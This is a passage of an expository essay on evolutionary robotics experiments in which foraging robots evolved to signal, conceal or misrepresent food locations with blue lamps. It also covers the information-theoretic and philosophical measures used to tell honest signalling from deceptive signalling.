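Among clones under colony selection, robots in 12 of the 20 replicates evolved to light up near the food, and robots in the other eight evolved to light up near the poison. Robots approached blue light in all 12 food-signalling populations and avoided it in seven of the eight poison-signalling populations. In both cases, a robot that had never touched the paper could use the signals of robots that had.

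Signalling food worked better than signalling poison, with mean scores of 259.6 and 197.0. Floreano and colleagues suggest two reasons. A robot at the food can keep signalling while it feeds, whereas a robot that stays at the poison loses points. The blue light also remains visible when a crowd of feeding robots blocks the food's red light.

Similar pairs of signal and response evolved in two of the other regimes:

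| Colony members | Selection among | Where robots lit up | Score compared with dark controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | Near food in 12 replicates, near poison in 8 | Higher |
| Clones | Individuals | Near food in some replicates, near poison in others | Higher |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Near food in some replicates, near poison in others | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Far from food in all 20 replicates | Lower |

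According to Mitri's thesis, the three gains ranged from 7.1% to 16.7%, and the loss was 4.7%. All four differences were statistically significant.

The two middle rows show that either relatedness or colony-level competition was enough for useful signals to evolve. Clones evolved them even when individuals competed, and unrelated robots evolved them when whole colonies competed. Useful signalling failed only when unrelated robots competed as individuals.

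### Why a worse system can last

Among clones under colony selection, no population abandoned poison signalling in the last 200 generations, even though it was clearly the worse system.

Switching is difficult because it requires two changes. If a colony lights up at the poison and steers away from blue, a mutation that moved the light to the food but left the steering alone would make the robots avoid the food. A mutation that reversed only the steering would make them drive towards the poison. Either mutation alone would lower the colony's score, and the colony would probably leave no descendants. A colony with both mutations would do better than its ancestors, but it would have to get them together. Biologists picture this as a landscape in which height represents fitness and a valley separates two peaks.

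Both changes are very unlikely to occur at once. Eight weights connect the blue inputs to the tracks, so reversing a robot's steering alone may take several changes. Suppose, for illustration, that a complete switch needed only four particular bits to flip together. Each bit flips with a probability of 0.01, so the chance for any one genome would be one in 100 million. A population of clone colonies produces only 50,000 new genomes in 500 generations.

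The valley seems to have been shallower in the other two regimes that gained from signalling. In populations that used the poison signal, clones under colony selection were lit for 82.3% of their time on the poison, compared with 18.3% for clones under individual selection and 24.0% for unrelated robots under colony selection. A colony that rarely uses its signal loses less while signalling is disrupted. Three replicates of clones under individual selection and one of unrelated robots under colony selection did switch from poison to food signalling in the last 200 generations.

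Chance events early in a population's history can determine which signalling system it ends up with. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012), in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, studied this in 20 populations of simulated robots that lived in groups of 20 clones. There was no poison, and robots could detect the food only when they were on top of it. The robots could glow blue or green. After 1,000 generations, all 20 populations used one of the colours to mark the food. In 11 of them, robots were otherwise almost always dark. In the other nine, robots often showed the second colour away from the food, so it signalled "no food here".

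The populations began to diverge within the first ten generations, although their arenas and rules were identical. In the nine that ended up with two signals, robots happened to use the second colour on the open floor early on, and other robots came to rely on it. Wischmann and colleagues established this by going back through every generation and blocking one colour in one place at a time. Blocking the second colour away from the food lowered scores in the two-signal populations in every generation after the first, but never made a significant difference in the one-signal populations.

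The simpler system was more efficient, with one-signal robots spending 19.6% of their time on the food and two-signal robots 16.8%. The order reversed when Wischmann and colleagues put ten robots from one population into an arena with ten from another. The one-signal robots' scores fell by 43.6% to 11.1%, while the two-signal robots' scores fell by only 16.1% to 14%. No population had met strangers while it was evolving, so selection could not have prepared any of them for this competition, and the more cumbersome two-signal system held up better by luck.

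### Rivals that light up in the wrong place

In the 2007 experiment, different replicate populations of clones settled on opposite signals, but unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up far from the food in all 20 populations. That consistency would be hard to explain as an accident of a few early mutations.

The 4.7% loss is small, but a population that never used its lamps would have done better. Selection allows the loss because robots in this regime compete as individuals, not as colonies. A robot breeds if it ranks among the best 200, and it can improve its rank by feeding more or by making its rivals feed less. If every robot makes its rivals feed less, the average across colonies falls.

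The receivers' behaviour was harder to explain. In 17 of the 20 replicates, robots tended to approach blue light, although a robot should do better by ignoring or avoiding the light if it appears mostly away from the food. If attraction and avoidance were equally likely, 17 or more replicates would show attraction in only about one in 800 experiments.

Floreano and colleagues suggested that the attraction was left over from an earlier stage. In the first generations, the robots' lamps went on and off at random. As robots became better at finding the food and staying there, more of the light came from around it. Suppose six of ten robots are on the grey paper, the other four are scattered around the arena, and each is lit half the time. On average, three lamps are on at the food and two elsewhere. But the paper covers only about 2% of the floor, so blue light is more than 60 times as dense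 there as in the rest of the arena. A newcomer that heads for the blue light will therefore probably find food, even though no robot is signalling.

This makes the light a cue, and selection favours robots that follow it. Once most robots do, a robot that glows while feeding attracts competitors, so going dark at the food leaves it more room. Glowing elsewhere may also draw rivals away from the food. On this account, the robots evolved to follow blue light while it still indicated where food was, and their signalling changed afterwards.

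In a separate set of runs, Floreano and colleagues forced robots to light up at random for the whole experiment, and the robots evolved an attraction to blue light. This shows that crowding alone can produce the attraction, but not that senders later took advantage of it. The 2007 paper mentions these runs without giving the data. In the original experiment, attraction weakened significantly over the last 200 generations, as it should if receivers were slowly adjusting to less useful lights. That would also happen if the lights had become uninformative without misleading anyone, and the paper's word "deceptive" fits only if the lights misled receivers. Two years later, Mitri and colleagues returned to these robots to follow the change from one generation to the next.

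## Robots that evolved to hide the location of food

Floreano and colleagues had proposed that their competing robots followed blue light because it had once come mostly from crowds at the food. If so, robots should become attracted to light while lamps are still going on and off at random, and lamp use at the food should fall only afterwards. Mitri and colleagues tested this order in two experiments, each with 20 replicates of 500 generations, in which unrelated robots competed as individuals. Chance alone controlled the lamps in one experiment, and the robots' genes controlled them in the other.

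### Light that marks the food by accident

In the experiment with random lamps, each robot's lamp had a 50% chance of being lit at each 50-millisecond step, regardless of the robot's location or genes, so whether a lamp was lit had no connection with food. Even so, in every generation after the second, blue light was significantly more intense around the food than elsewhere in the arena.

As in the 2007 explanation, there was more light near the food because the robots gathered there. After generation 9, the robots were significantly attracted to blue light. Their attraction averaged 0.2 from then on, meaning that approaches outnumbered retreats by about 20 in every 100 tests near a lit robot.

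Because the lamps couldn't evolve, the experiment also supplies a baseline. It shows how much the light reveals when selection leaves the lamps alone.

### How much the light reveals

To compare the two experiments, Mitri and colleagues needed a number for how well blue light predicted the direction of food. They divided each robot's view into quarters and, at every step until it reached the food, ranked the quarters from most to least blue light. They then worked out how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest, and so on. If those four proportions are *p*₁ to *p*₄, the uncertainty about where the food lies is

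*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄).

This is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. It is zero if the food always lies in the same-ranked quarter, and reaches its maximum of ln 4, or about 1.386, if the food lies in each of them equally often. The information index is the proportion of that maximum uncertainty that the light removes:

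*I* = (1.386 − *H*) / 1.386.

Suppose the food lies in the brightest quarter 49% of the time and in the others 25%, 16% and 10% of the time (invented figures):

| Quarter of the robot's view | Proportion of time with food, *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest | 0.49 | 0.350 |
| Second brightest | 0.25 | 0.347 |
| Third brightest | 0.16 | 0.293 |
| Darkest | 0.10 | 0.230 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.220 |

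The index is then (1.386 − 1.220) / 1.386, or about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with an index this low, a robot that turned towards the brightest quarter would face the food about half the time, twice as often as one that guessed.

Reversing the four proportions, so that the food is usually in the *darkest* quarter, also gives 0.12. If the food were always in the darkest quarter, the index would be 1. The index measures how much information the light carries about the food's location, whether or not the signal is honest, so a population that lit up everywhere except at the food could score highly. Determining whether the light leads robots to the food or away from it requires other evidence, such as where robots light their lamps and how well they do by following the light.

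The index also includes steps at which a robot sees no blue light, so it can fall because robots use their lamps less or because they use them in less informative places.

### From cue to concealment

When genes controlled the lamps, the experiment began much like the one with random light. The first robots had random connection weights, and for three generations robots were lit about half the time in every part of the arena. As the robots became better at finding the food, their light became more informative, and the index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16.

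By then, glowing at the food had become a disadvantage because it attracted competitors. Lamp use fell throughout the arena, but it fell most at the food.

| Generation | What happened when lamps could evolve |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Robots were lit about half the time everywhere |
| 16 | Information peaked at 0.12 |
| 16–46 | Information fell steeply |
| After 22 | Information stayed below the level in the random-light experiment |
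| 36 | Attraction to blue light stopped rising and began to fall |
| After 52 | Robots were consistently lit less at the food than at the poison |
| 50–100 | Information settled at a low level |

The comparison with random light is the strongest evidence that the robots evolved concealment. Robots in both experiments evolved to gather at the food, but their light became less informative about its location only in the experiment where light emission could evolve, so foraging alone does not explain the change. Attraction to the light also kept rising in the random-light experiment after generation 36, when it had begun to fall in the other experiment.

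The order of events also fits. The robots' attraction to light kept rising for 20 generations after the information it provided had peaked, so for a while they followed light that had become less useful. They had inherited this response from ancestors for which it worked better.

Information had also fallen a long way before the difference in lamp use near food and near poison became consistent. The robots may have first used their lamps less everywhere and only later started using them even less near the food. But the difference could also have started earlier and not shown up reliably in 20 replicates until generation 52.

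### How one weight can hide the food

The robot in the earlier example switched between hiding food and advertising it when two of its weights changed sign, but changing a single weight can be enough. For example, a robot's lamp might depend on only two of its 11 inputs. One is a constant input of −1 with a weight of −0.3, which contributes 0.3 to the lamp's total. The other is the food input, which has a weight of *w* and changes from 0 to 1 when the robot reaches the grey paper.

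Away from the food, the total is 0.3, which is above zero, so the lamp is on. On the food, the total is 0.3 + *w*. A robot with a *w* of 0.2 has a total of 0.5, so its lamp stays on and advertises the food. A robot with a *w* of −0.8 has a total of −0.5, so its lamp turns off. The two robots can otherwise be identical, driving in the same way, finding food equally quickly and responding identically to other robots' lamps.

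A single mutation can turn an advertiser into a concealer. Each weight takes up eight bits of the genome, and if those bits form an ordinary binary number, flipping the first one changes the weight by about 1, enough to take *w* from 0.2 to −0.8. Since each bit flips with a probability of 0.01, about ten of every 1,000 offspring will have this mutation. The reverse mutation is just as likely, so a population of concealers keeps producing advertisers.

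Selection does not protect a concealer against mutations that would make its offspring light up at the food. The imaginary robot is dark there whenever *w* is below −0.3, so it gets the same score with a weight of −0.4 as with −0.9. But at −0.4 its offspring are more likely to light up, because a small mutation is enough to cross the threshold.

The real robots were more complicated because the camera inputs also affected the lamp. For example, a robot might go dark when alone on the food and light up again when it saw other lamps nearby. Such a robot would conceal the food for only part of its time there.

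### Why the robots never went completely dark

Selection continued for hundreds of generations after information began to fall, but never eliminated it. Over the last ten generations, robots were still lit for about 12% of their time at the food. They also remained slightly attracted to blue light, and this attraction averaged 0.06 from generation 36 onwards. In an interview for *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution* (2009), Mitri concluded from this that evolution doesn't necessarily arrive at the optimal solution, which here would have been complete suppression.

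A robot that glows at the food loses points only if others respond. While the light helps robots find food, they are strongly attracted to it, and a glowing robot soon draws competitors. As fewer robots glow at the food, following the light becomes less useful, so the attraction weakens. Glowing then draws fewer competitors, so selection for concealment weakens as concealment spreads, while mutation continues to produce robots that glow at the food.

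Eventually, selection removes these robots only as fast as mutation adds them, a state called mutation-selection balance. A simple model (not one that Mitri and colleagues used) shows why the weakening matters so much. Suppose every robot is either always lit or always dark at the food, and *s* is the proportion that are lit. In each generation, mutation turns a proportion *u* of dark robots into lit ones. Lit robots have fewer offspring than dark ones by a proportion *a*, which represents how strongly other robots are attracted to light. When *s* is small, selection removes about *a* × *s* of the population per generation and mutation adds about *u*, so the two balance when

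*a* × *s* = *u*.

If attraction stays fixed, *s* is *u* divided by a constant, which is close to the mutation rate itself when attraction is strong. But if attraction falls in step with the number of lit robots, so that *a* equals *s*, the balance becomes *s*² = *u*, and *s* is the square root of the mutation rate:

| Mutation rate, *u* | Lit at the food if attraction is fixed at 0.5 | Lit at the food if attraction tracks *s* |
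|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 1% |

At the higher mutation rate, five times as many robots stay lit when attraction tracks their number. (The 10% is close to the 12% in the experiment, but that is partly luck, since the model's penalty for glowing is arbitrary.)

There is some direct evidence for the weakening. In every generation, Mitri and colleagues measured selection by how strongly glowing at the food was associated with a lower score. Selection tended to be stronger in generations when robots were more attracted to light, as expected, but the correlation was weak. It averaged 0.13, where 1 is perfect, and was statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 replicates.

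### Fewer mutations, but no less information

If mutation keeps some robots lit, reducing it should make the population darker. Mitri and colleagues tested this by cutting the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold from generation 250 onwards. They waited until then because populations given the lower rates from the start had too little variation to evolve good foraging.

Lamp use at the food fell by only a third, from 12% to 8%, and there was no significant change in information or in attraction to blue light. Mitri and colleagues explain that fewer harmful mutations also made the robots better foragers, so more of them gathered at the food, which offset each robot's lower lamp use. Their measure of robot concentration near the food rose from 0.83 to 0.91. If this is the food's share of robot density across the arena, as in the paper's matching measure for light, then density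 at the food roughly doubled relative to everywhere else. That could easily make up for a one-third fall in lamp use.

The result is still hard to reconcile with the simple model. In that model, cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold reduces lamp use tenfold if attraction changes in proportion to lamp use, and a hundredfold if attraction is fixed. Attraction hardly changed in the experiment, so lamp use should have fallen much further than it did.

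The average may hide large differences between populations. At the normal mutation rate, the standard deviation of lamp use at the food was 0.10, and at the lower rate it was 0.24, three times the mean. Two populations that were lit for 78% of their time at the food and 18 that were almost completely dark would produce the lower rate's mean and standard deviation. With so few mutations and so little recombination, a population might keep a bad combination of genes for a long time. This would explain why the average fell so little, but would make it harder to explain why information persisted in the darker populations.

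The two published accounts also state the mutation rates differently. Both report a hundredfold reduction, but the paper gives it as 0.1 to 0.001 per locus and Mitri's thesis as 0.01 to 0.0001. These are probably the same rates in different units. The paper's methods section gives a normal rate of 0.01 per bit, at which a gene of eight bits has a 1 − 0.99⁸ = 0.077 chance of at least one change, which rounds to 0.1.

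*The evolution of communication in robots*, Mitri's short summary of her doctoral work, says the robots never fully suppressed their cues because of mutation. Mutation is part of the explanation, since without new mutants selection would have nothing left to remove. But the amount of light that remained also depended on how strongly robots responded to it and how well they foraged, and changing the mutation rate changed their foraging too.

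Mitri suggests that the same kind of balance could occur in societies that police cheats. Effective policing makes cheating rare, so the police have little to do and selection for policing weakens. Cheats can then survive at a low level. She cites theoretical models in which mutation maintains both cheating and policing.

### A few robots that still advertised

The robots also varied a lot within the populations. Mitri and colleagues examined all 200,000 robots from the last ten generations of the 20 replicates. Most of them, 61.5%, were never lit at the food, but 11.2% were lit for more than half of their time there, so the average, about 12% of the time at the food, does not describe a typical robot.

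Responses to light varied just as widely. 32.6% of the robots tended to move away from blue light, while 36.1% were more than twice as attracted to it as the average. Both kinds were still present in the populations after 500 generations of selection.

This is what population genetics predicts when selection is weak. A mutation that makes a robot ignore or avoid the light does little harm if the light reveals little, so such mutations build up. When lamps flashed at random and the light was more informative, the standard deviation of the robots' responses was 0.13, compared with 0.15 when lamps could evolve, a small but statistically significant difference.

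Biologists have had trouble confirming this prediction in living species, mainly because they can rarely measure the strength of selection directly. Some studies have instead assumed that selection is stronger on traits such as the timing of reproduction than on body shape, and these have not found the expected pattern. With robots, researchers could change how informative the light was without changing the rest of the task.

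Mitri and colleagues think weak selection might also help explain why camouflage varies so much within some moth species. If most moths are hard to find, a predator may gain little by getting better at spotting them, so an imperfectly camouflaged moth may lose little. The robot experiments can't show whether this happens in moths. Mitri said in the 2009 interview that her group didn't claim its robots were the same as any animal, only that they could give biologists ideas to test next.

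### Why robots still followed the light

The robots' attraction to blue light was puzzling in 2007, because they lit up mostly away from the food. The later work suggests that the light still gave a weak indication of where the food was.

Suppose six robots are on the food and four are elsewhere, and that robots are lit for 12% of their time on the food and 30% of their time elsewhere (the 30% is invented). On average, 0.7 lamps are lit at the food and 1.2 in the rest of the arena. But the rest of the arena covers more than 95% of the floor, so the light is still over 20 times as dense at the food. A robot that follows a lamp will often fail to find food, but the food is still the spot most likely to have a lit lamp.

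Scores in the evolved populations are consistent with this. Mitri's thesis compares robots with different responses to blue light and finds the highest average score among those slightly attracted to it, with a response of 0.09. Their time on the food minus their time on the poison was about 29% of the trial. But robots with responses from −0.29 to 0.37 did not score significantly worse, so mild attraction was at best slightly better than ignoring the light.

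That range includes 97.7% of the robots. The other 2.3%, which were strongly attracted to blue light or strongly repelled by it, scored an average of only 0.01, so they gained almost nothing. Mitri concludes that these few robots are the reason populations with working lamps did worse than populations without working lamps.

The extreme robots probably explain only part of the drop in scores. If 2.3% of a population scores close to zero, its average falls by about 2.2%, but working lamps reduced scores by 4.7%. The extreme robots could also have lowered other robots' scores by getting in their way. But populations without lamps must also have had some mutants that foraged badly, and a fair comparison would subtract their effect.

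Still, the explanation would account for a loss that selection seemed unable to remove. In populations with disabled lamps, there is no blue light, so mutations in the weights that steer a robot by blue light have no effect. When the lamps work, the same mutations can make a robot chase every light it sees, or drive away from food because another robot is glowing there. These robots rarely reproduce, but mutation creates new ones in every generation.

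On this account, at least some of the loss comes from having a light-sensitive steering system that mutation can break. That loss could occur even if rivals did not mislead the average robot. This fits Mitri's conclusion that the robots were suppressing information, not deceiving. She compares them to animals that stay silent when they find food.

### When both sides gain from the cue

Selection can instead make an accidental cue more informative if agents lose nothing by informing others. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues, 2023), simulated agents had a shared interest in finding food.

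The agents worked in pairs on a circular track with a nest and five feeding sites, only one of which had food at a time. Only the sender could detect the food, and only when it reached the right site. A pair's score depended on how long the receiver spent on the food at the end of the trial, so a sender gained nothing by keeping the location to itself. When both agents were in the nest, the sender could transmit a signal and vary its strength.

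Without communication, no population scored above 0.2, which a receiver could get by going to the same site every time. With communication, the average reached 0.472 after 25,000 generations. The receivers relied on the timing of the signal. A sender returned to the nest sooner if the food was close, so the moment its signal began indicated where the food was. When Bernard and colleagues shifted that moment, scores fell significantly in 38 of the 40 populations. They had expected senders to use signals of different strengths for different sites, but the strength hardly varied.

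Arrival time, like the light from crowded robots, revealed the food's location before it had evolved to do so. Receivers soon used this information. On average, a population's score rose above 0.2 only 1.4 generations after senders' arrival times first varied with the food's location. In this case, though, selection preserved the information and turned it into a signal.

The agents had more complex networks than those of Mitri's robots and a different task, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of shared interests. The 2007 experiment comes closer because clones and unrelated robots foraged in the same arena with the same controllers. Useful signals evolved among the clones. Bernard and colleagues also measured how much sooner communication evolves when an accidental cue is available. When they made senders move at a constant speed in one direction, so that arrival times revealed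 nothing, the agents still evolved to use signal strength. This system eventually worked better, with an average score of 0.510, but populations took 42 times as many generations to score above 0.2.

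## Measuring concealment and deception

A robot can keep rivals from its food by leaving its lamp off, flashing it at random or lighting it in the wrong place. An observer can't tell which of these it is doing from a count of its flashes. Yet field biologists often have little more than such a count, and many use the frequency of a signal to judge how honest it is. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (2011), Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested this method on robots, whose cameras directly recorded what receivers saw.

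### Five levels of relatedness

The arena and scoring were much the same as before, and robots again competed as individuals. Each group now had eight members, but only six could fit at the food. The earlier experiments had compared clones with unrelated robots. This one added three intermediate levels of relatedness by mixing clones and other robots in the same group.

Relatedness here is the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. In a group of eight robots where six share one genome and the other two each have their own, the sender is one of the six with probability 6/8, and five of the remaining seven robots are then its clones. The other two robots have no clones, so relatedness is 6/8 × 5/7 = 0.54. Relatedness is 0.75 in a group with seven clones and one robot with a different genome, and 0.25 in a group made up of three sets of clones with three, three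 and two members.

Mitri's thesis describes 20 replicates at each level of relatedness, and the published paper describes 30. In both, robots foraged better as relatedness rose from 0 to 0.75, but full clones did no better than robots at 0.75.

How often the robots lit their lamps did not change significantly with relatedness. In the published data, the correlation was only 0.10. With higher relatedness, the robots were lit more at the food and less at the poison and on the open floor. These changes largely cancelled out in the total, so counting flashes alone would have missed the effect of relatedness on signalling.

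The count also did not reliably predict how well a population foraged. Populations that flashed more tended to score higher if they were made up of clones (a correlation of 0.88) but lower if the robots were unrelated (−0.49), and there was no significant relationship at the three levels of relatedness in between.

The robots faced no penalty for flashing, which might have made how often they flashed a less informative measure than it would be in animals. Mitri and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a penalty of 0.04 points for every step with the lamp on. This time, robots flashed more at higher relatedness, and more flashing went with better foraging at the three highest levels of relatedness but still with worse foraging at the two lowest.

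Animal signals are ambiguous in the same way. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, while ground squirrels are more likely to give alarm calls when relatives are nearby. Biologists take both the weaker begging and the more likely calling as evidence of more reliable signalling among kin. The effects differ because a chick that begs harder takes food from its nestmates, whereas a squirrel's alarm mostly benefits others.

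Bacteria seem to behave like the squirrels. In the selection experiment reported in *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling*, populations evolving at lower relatedness came to express less of a gene involved in making a signal molecule. Measuring the amount of signal works for bacteria because less signal means less help, but applying the same rule to swallows would be misleading.

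### What the receiver sees

Mitri and colleagues measured the signal from the receiver's side with a reliability index, *R*. It has the same formula as the information index *I* from the 2009 experiment, but leaves out every step at which a robot sees no blue light. *R* therefore measures how much robots could learn from the light when they can see it, whereas *I* covers the whole search.

*I* and *R* can differ widely. In the thesis data, populations of clones had an average *I* of 0.16 and an average *R* of 0.36. The gap would be larger if robots saw blue light at only 10% of steps and the food was always in the brightest quarter of the view at those steps. *R* would then be 1, and *I* would be about 0.01 if the program ranked the four quarters at random when all were dark.

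Comparing the two indices therefore helps distinguish silence from noise. If robots hide the food by rarely using their lamps, *I* falls but *R* may stay high. If they flash often but without regard to the food, both are low.

Like *I*, *R* doesn't distinguish true signals from false ones. Mitri's glossary defines reliability as the probability that a signal benefits its receiver more than an unselected cue would, but her formula would give the highest possible value to a light that always led its followers away from the food. Ignoring direction makes sense in this arena because a colony that marks the poison also informs its members. Still, a high *R* isn't enough on its own to show that signals are honest.

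In the relatedness experiment, that evidence came from where the robots lit their lamps. *R* rose with relatedness (rank correlation 0.59 in the thesis, ordinary correlation 0.58 in the paper). Robots also lit their lamps more at the food and less at the poison, so most of the added information probably directed other robots toward the food.

*R* also predicted foraging better than the count did. At every level of relatedness above 0, populations with more reliable light had higher scores, and all four correlations were above 0.6. Unrelated robots showed no such relationship, but their light was unreliable in every replicate, which left little variation to explain.

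Biologists can't usually read an animal's sensory inputs as easily as a robot's. Mitri and colleagues hope that advances in neuroscience and molecular genetics will make similar measurements possible in living species.

### What to compare it with

A low value of *R* doesn't establish concealment, because the light might never have revealed much. The robot experiments used three controls, each with a different part of the communication system disabled:

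| Experiment | What the researchers disabled | What the control measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The lamps | How well robots forage with no blue light |
| 2009 | Genetic control of the lamps | How much the light reveals if selection can't change its use |
| 2011 | The robots' ability to see blue | How lamp use and foraging evolve if no one can respond to light |

In the 2011 control, the robots were blind, so mutations still changed when a robot lit its lamp but did not affect any robot's score. Relatedness had no significant effect on foraging among these robots, so its effect on sighted robots must have come through the light.

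Among unrelated robots, light was a significantly less reliable sign of food when the robots could see than when they were blind. Blind robots gave away the food by accident when they gathered there. The difference is good evidence that sighted robots concealed food from their rivals, and it doesn't depend on the random lamps of the 2009 experiment.

The sighted robots also scored significantly lower than the blind ones, which is harder to explain. Mitri and colleagues say that selection had removed the accidental information and so reduced performance. That explains the difference in reliability but not the difference in scores. The blind robots could not see the light and gained nothing from it, so being able to see it must have done the sighted robots some harm.

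The light may have misled the robots, or mutations may have damaged the way some robots steered by light. The thesis gives the second explanation for the loss in the 2009 populations. The blind control can't distinguish between these explanations, because blinding a robot removes both effects.

Researchers could test whether misleading light or mutation is the better explanation by blocking the blue channel in one robot at a time, using robots that evolved with sight. Wischmann and colleagues blocked colours in a similar way to find out which signals mattered. If typical robots foraged better with the light blocked, the light had been misleading them. If only a few robots that steer erratically improved, mutation would be the better explanation.

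### One lamp, four senders

A small example makes it easier to see what each measurement can detect. A receiver meets a robot and must decide whether to stay or search elsewhere. The food is equally likely to be here or elsewhere. The robot is lit in 20% of the cases where food is here and in 60% of the cases where it is elsewhere. In 100 encounters, this gives:

| | Food here | Food elsewhere | Total |
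|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Lamp dark | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Before looking at the lamp, the receiver has a 0.50 chance of finding food here. The chance falls to 10/40 = 0.25 if the lamp is lit and rises to 40/60 = 0.67 if it is dark. A dark lamp is therefore informative too, and a receiver that stays near dark robots and leaves lit ones finds the food 70 times in 100.

The table below compares the same sender with three others. The information column gives the share of the receiver's initial uncertainty that the lamp removes, calculated from Shannon entropy as before.

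| Sender | Lit, food here | Lit, food elsewhere | Flashes in 100 encounters | Information | Success if receiver follows light | Success if receiver avoids light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Random | 40% | 40% | 40 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly false | 20% | 60% | 40 | 12% | 30% | 70% |
| Mostly honest | 60% | 20% | 40 | 12% | 70% | 30% |

An observer can identify the silent sender by counting flashes, but can't tell the random, false and honest senders apart that way. Measuring the information in the flashes distinguishes the random sender from the other two, but gives the same value for the false and honest senders. To tell those two apart, the observer has to know how receivers respond and how well they do as a result.

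### Worse off than with no signal

Under Mitri's test, a signal is deceptive if it evolved because it makes receivers less successful than others that don't receive it. In the example, a receiver succeeds 50% of the time with no lamp to look at, but only 30% of the time when it follows the mostly false lamp. The lamp is therefore deceptive if it evolved because of this harm.

Once receivers have adapted to avoid the light, they succeed 70% of the time and the light no longer passes the test, even though the sender hasn't changed. The test result therefore depends on both the sender and the receiver at that point in their evolution.

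The test also excludes bluffing, mimicry and camouflage. Mitri's thesis classifies these as unreliable but not deceptive, although other researchers use mimicry as a standard example of deception.

### Probabilities that move the wrong way

In 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a different test, based on how a signal changes the probabilities of states of the world. Fallis and Lewis examine it in detail in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. He measures both benefit and expense against what would have happened if the receiver had known the true state.

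Skyrms wanted a definition of deception that would cover even bacteria, so he based it on probabilities rather than beliefs. It does not require the sender to intend to deceive.

If receivers have adapted to the mostly false sender, the test uses the probabilities in the first table. When the lamp is lit and the food is elsewhere, the receiver's probability of "elsewhere" rises from 0.50 to 0.75, so these 30 flashes move the receiver towards the truth even though they look like lies.

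The lamp misinforms the receiver in the other 30 of the 100 encounters. In ten it is lit on the food, and in 20 it is dark away from the food. All 30 count as deceptive if the sender gains whenever the receiver misses the food. The mostly honest sender also produces 30 such cases, because to an adapted receiver the two senders use the same code with the meanings of light and dark swapped.

The count changes if the receiver still reads the mostly false lamp as mostly honest, because its probabilities then move the wrong way in 70 encounters. The test therefore depends on the receiver's own probabilities, which a robot with 33 connection weights doesn't store. A researcher can infer them from how the robot steers, or can calculate what the light would mean to a perfectly adapted receiver. Fallis and Lewis assume that receivers respond as well as possible, partly to show that deception doesn't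 depend on foolish victims.

That assumption causes trouble with mimicry. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses a predator that copies the mating flash of its prey. If the prey have adapted, and predators and mates send the flash equally often, seeing it is no evidence of a mate over a predator. It is then unclear why the copied flash is deceptive, though most people would say it is. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis describe the puzzle as one in which the prey learns something true, that it is facing either the real thing or a mimic. They propose a new account of signal content under which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

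### Vague signals that count as deceptive

The main objection to Skyrms's test is that it catches too much. Fallis and Lewis illustrate one of his games with an imaginary species that has equal numbers of terrestrial, amphibious and purely aquatic females. A male chooses where to mate, and each pair of payoffs below gives the female's first:

| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
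| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Purely aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and aquatic females send a different one. A male that receives the first signal does best to choose the beach. If the female is amphibious, she gets 10 and he gets 8. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water, getting 10 himself and leaving her with 2.

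By Skyrms's test, the amphibious female has deceived the male. Her signal raised the probability that she was terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, and she benefited to his detriment. But the signal also raised the probability that she was amphibious from 1/3 to 1/2, so in effect it only conveyed that she was one or the other, which is true.

His total error, the sum of the squared distances between his estimates and the truth, falls from 0.67 before the signal to 0.50 after it, so overall the signal brought him closer to the facts. If amphibious females instead sometimes used a signal that came mostly from terrestrial females, it could lower the probability he gives to "amphibious" and increase his total error, which would make it misleading on either measure.

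Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's basic idea that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that the sender benefits from sending, but they reject his way of deciding when a signal misleads. This also undermines his claim to have refuted Immanuel Kant's view that universal deception is impossible, because on their account the signals in his example aren't deceptive.

Mitri's test is also difficult to apply to the mating game, because whether a signal harms a male depends on whether one looks at a single encounter or at all of them. Without signals, males do best by always choosing the water, which gives them an average payoff of 6.7. With signals, they average 8.7. But a male that meets an amphibious female gets only 8 with a signal, when he would have received 10 without one.

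Martínez makes a related objection in *Deception as cooperation*. He finds that some arrangements count as deceptive under Skyrms's test even though they are perfectly cooperative and exploit no one. He treats the sender and receiver as joint managers of a communication channel, each trying to reduce its own kind of error. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* compares this model to an engineer's picture of a message passing through an encoder, a channel and a decoder.

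The earlier example of food along a ten-metre wall shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the food is at six metres, the sender wants the receiver at seven, and the sender truthfully signals "far". The receiver stops at 6.5 metres, which is better for the sender and worse for the receiver than stopping at the food's exact spot. The signal has also made some wrong spots seem more likely to the receiver, so it meets Skyrms's conditions. But without the signal the receiver would have stopped at five metres, which is worse for both.

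Philosophers have suggested several other repairs. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2011) treats a use of a signal as suspect if receivers would stop responding to the signal were that its only use. McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, compares how an individual uses a signal with how the population uses it. Fallis and Lewis reject both proposals.

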